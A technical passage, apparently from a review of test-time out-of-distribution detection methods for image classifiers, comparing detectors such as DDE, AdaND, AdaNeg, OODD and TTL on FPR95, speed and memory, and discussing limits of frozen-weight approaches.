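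On an RTX 3090, DDE took 1.84 minutes for a test that took AdaND 6.59 minutes. The paper also reports speeds of 545 images a second for DDE and 285 for AdaND, but these don't match the times. If both methods processed the same number of images and DDE's speed is right, AdaND processed only about 152 a second. DDE used more memory, 5.41 GiB against 4.57 GiB. If it stores every covariance matrix in full, the 2,000 matrices for ImageNet alone take about 2 GB.

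### Detection with and without gradients

The ImageNet-1k test that Ye and colleagues used for TTL allows a direct comparison. It includes AdaNeg, a 2024 method that extends NegLabel's fixed list with a memory of features from test images and uses no gradients. Zhu and colleagues report results for several of the same detectors on the same four OOD sets:

| Detector | Learns by backpropagation in use | Average FPR95, Ye and colleagues | Average FPR95, Zhu and colleagues |
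|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | No | 42.77% | 42.74% |
| OODD | No | 23.64% | 19.90% |
| AdaNeg | No | 19.22% | 18.92% |
| AdaND | Yes | 24.50% | 16.00% |
| TTL | Yes | 12.46% | not tested |
| DDE | No | not tested | 9.80% |

In Ye and colleagues' results, TTL beats the gradient-free methods AdaNeg and OODD, but both of these beat AdaND. In the other set of results, AdaND beats AdaNeg and OODD, and DDE does best. Whether a detector uses gradients therefore doesn't by itself determine which one performs best.

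The starting point may matter as much. The separate results in *OODD* average to an FPR95 of 24.8% when the method is added to MCM and 18.8% when it is added to NegLabel, which could explain why the two comparisons give different figures for OODD. DDE also starts from NegLabel's word list. TTL did slightly better than DDE when it had the same starting point (8.23%), and so did TINS, though TINS also used labeled images.

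The gradient-free DDE wrongly accepted 58.6% of near outliers (FPR95), compared with 67.5% for AdaNeg and 69.1% for AdaND.

A memory can also make detection worse when conditions change. With CLIP as the backbone, Lee and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 10.5% for AdaNeg and 14.4% for MCM on uncorrupted images. On corrupted images, AdaNeg's FPR95 rose to 66.6%, worse than MCM's 63.1%, while DART's was 8.8%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table above because this test was much easier, as MCM's 14.4% shows.

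### What frozen weights leave unsolved

Even a perfect OOD detector doesn't correct the classifier's mistakes on ID images, such as a bus in fog. In the DOCO tests on ImageNet-C, the frozen network misclassified about half of the ID images, and a perfect detector would have accepted all of them. DOCO's updates reduced these errors. DDE can improve the predicted classes without gradients, but its published tests use CLIP, whose image features may allow more correction than those of a small network trained on a few classes.

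A fixed threshold can also become unsuitable even though the weights never change. Until OODD's queue is full, adding features to it can raise an input's fifth-largest similarity to the OOD dictionary but cannot lower it. Scores can therefore drop for buses as well as trams.

Mistakes are easier to undo than with changed weights, however, because an operator can clear a contaminated memory without changing the classifier. DART's state is small enough that a camera could save separate prototypes for day, night and fog, though it would need a way to select the right set.

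STREAM-OOD (2026) is about detecting change over a sequence of inputs, a different task from judging each input separately. An operator could use an alarm for such changes to decide when to clear a memory or recompute a threshold, but the system would still need a detector to decide whether to accept each image.
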